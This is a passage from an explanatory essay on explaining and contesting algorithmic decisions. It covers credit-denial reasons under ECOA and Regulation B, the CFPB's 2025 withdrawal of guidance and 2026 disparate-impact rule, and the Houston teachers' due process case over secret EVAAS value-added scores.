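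The lender also has to choose the reference applicant, just as it had to choose a comparison group for the scorecard. Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation because even ten inputs can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs often use a sample of orders or exploit the structure of a particular model. Some attribution methods instead fit a simple formula to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of the applicant, and take the reasons from that formula. The formula may approximate the model poorly, and Rudin and Carlson made this objection to ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

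The CFPB raised this problem in a footnote to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Explanations added afterwards only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Validation could expose a bad approximation, but it could not settle the disagreement in the table, because both columns describe the model exactly. The commentary's "substantially similar" test doesn't help much either, since its two approved methods start from factor scores that an opaque model doesn't have. A lender could try several attribution methods and use whichever gave the least embarrassing reasons.

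### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. On this reading, the law can require a lender to use a less accurate model if it can't give such reasons for the decisions of its most accurate one.

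In a second circular, released in 2023, the CFPB (2024) addressed the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thinks the profession is a sign of low future income. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, instead of just citing "purchasing history".

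The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. But the circulars were only statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements. The statute, Regulation B and its commentary remained in force. They include the rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors a lender used, and they make no exception for complicated models.

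The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement. Lenders have less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them over a vague or inaccurate explanation, and Morgan Lewis reports that the agency has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general and bank regulators can still enforce consumer finance laws. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

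### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

In April 2026 the CFPB changed a different part of Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a group protected by the Act, such as women or people of a particular national origin, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

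Under the new version, in force since 21 July 2026, the CFPB takes the position that ECOA contains no such test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The duty to give reasons did not change. The National Consumer Law Center's critical analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), lists the section on these notices among the parts the CFPB left untouched.

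The change still affects audits, because truthful reasons for individual refusals can hide a pattern. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and accurately gives each of them the reason "length of residence", no single letter would show that the criterion excludes recent immigrants far more often than other applicants. An auditor could find this by comparing results across groups, without having to read the model's criteria. That comparison could be the basis of a case under the effects test, but under the new rule someone suing under ECOA would also need evidence of intent. NCLC points out that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other loans.

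The effects test also gave lenders a reason to look for alternative models. If many models are almost equally accurate, as Rudin argues, one of them may exclude fewer members of a protected group with little or no loss of accuracy, but a lender can find it only by considering models other than its current one.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington on 27 May, challenges the rule. The plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for detecting and reducing discrimination in credit models. They argue that the CFPB misread the statute, ignored evidence and rushed the process. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and the plaintiffs say the Supreme Court read similar wording in employment law to cover effects as well as intentions. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997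 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB responds that the best reading of the text does not include disparate impact, and that it must make the regulation match the text.

The two sides will not finish filing their arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group brought a second case in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

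### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers using EVAAS, a value-added model licensed from the software company SAS. A value-added model is meant to estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress on standardised tests. The teachers knew why their jobs were at risk, but they could not check their scores.

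In general terms, EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the average across Texas. The system then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{EVAAS score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

A teacher with an index of at least −1 but less than 1 had "no detectable difference" from average, and one below −2 was "well below" it. For example, a score of −3 with a standard error of 2 gives an index of −1.5, which counted as "below". The same score with a standard error of 1.25 gives −2.4, or "well below". Anyone can follow this last step, but the score itself came from many layers of calculation that SAS kept secret, even from the district.

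Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal for two years, then 30%. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The share who left each year rose from 20.3% to 25.0% over three years, far below the 85% this goal implied.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith described how little anyone outside SAS could check. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the underlying code than any teacher would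 get.

Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. Smith concluded that the correctness of each score depended on the correctness of all of them. A teacher would therefore also need the data behind other people's scores to check her own.

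#### The due process claim

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deprive people of property without due process of law, and a public teacher's contracted job can count as property. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error".

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Houston's teachers had similarly received a general description of EVAAS and instructions for reading their reports, neither of which would let them find an error in a particular score.

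The district objected that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to replicate a score to the last decimal point. Smith replied that an error of one hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different category. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court had accepted a similar argument about COMPAS, allowing judges to use it in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Smith found the argument implausible in Houston, where district policy defined ineffective teachers by this score and set a target for removing them.

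Smith wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. He did not order SAS to publish anything. Under that remedy, the district would have to choose between using the scores to dismiss teachers and letting SAS keep its method secret.

The district had asked Smith to reject all the claims without a trial. He refused to reject this one, but he did not finally decide that the district had violated the Constitution.

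#### The district's defence of the scores

The district had a better case on statistical merit. It pointed out that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance to evaluate teachers, and that much of the academic community had endorsed value-added models. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) names the economists Tom Kane and John Friedman as witnesses for the district. One of the teachers' own experts agreed there was fairly good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effectiveness, defined as their causal impact on students' growth in test results.

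The teachers replied that the scores were volatile, depended on the choice of test and model, and often disagreed with other measures of teaching. They also argued that the type and size of a teacher's classes biased the scores.

Smith did not have to decide who was right, because courts require very little to reject a claim like the teachers', which was that the policy had no rational connection with the aim of employing effective teachers. In a case about a related SAS system in Tennessee, a federal court had accepted results with 68% statistical confidence, partly because a party can win a civil trial on a 51% probability. Smith dismissed the teachers' claim because governments may use "blunt tools". He also dismissed claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

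The surviving due process claim concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, with the right data and properly working software. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor measure of teaching, and scores that predict student progress well on average can still include one that is wrong because of a typing error. The district's statistical evidence therefore did not rebut the claim.

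#### The settlement

The parties settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel that included teachers to discuss the appraisal process. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it.

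Under the agreement, the district could still have used a value-added model that teachers were able to test. But because the case ended without a trial, the court never ruled on exactly how much data and code a teacher would need to test it.

### Reasons for a result or the means to check it

| | ECOA and Regulation B | Due process, as applied in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Lenders | Public bodies that take away something the Constitution protects, such as a job under contract |
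| What the person should receive | The principal reasons for the refusal | Enough information to find an error in the score |
| Whether the person must be able to reproduce the score | No | Probably, if the decision depends on it |
| Whether the method can stay secret | Yes, apart from the principal factors | Yes, but the public body may then be unable to use it for dismissals |

A letter of the kind ECOA requires might have given a Houston teacher "student growth in mathematics" as the principal reason. That would have been true, but it would not have helped her find an error in the calculation. A refused borrower with the rights the teachers claimed would be much better off, at least if the lender used a scorecard, because she could check the four facts about herself, look up the points for each and add them up. EVAAS scores would have been hard to check even with a published formula, because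 each one depended on the test results of many other students.

Reproducing a score doesn't require legible criteria, however. An expert with SAS's program and all the data could have rerun the calculation without understanding it, and a district could in principle let an expert do the same with a large neural network. Teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from even a one-page formula if the district kept it secret. The Houston ruling is about access, and the secrecy of COMPAS raises the same problem.

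Access would also have helped answer the question Smith left open, whether the scores measured good teaching. The plaintiffs suspected that the system gave lower scores to teachers of English learners or high-achieving students. An expert running the program could have changed the mix of students in a class, kept their progress the same, and seen whether the teacher's score fell.
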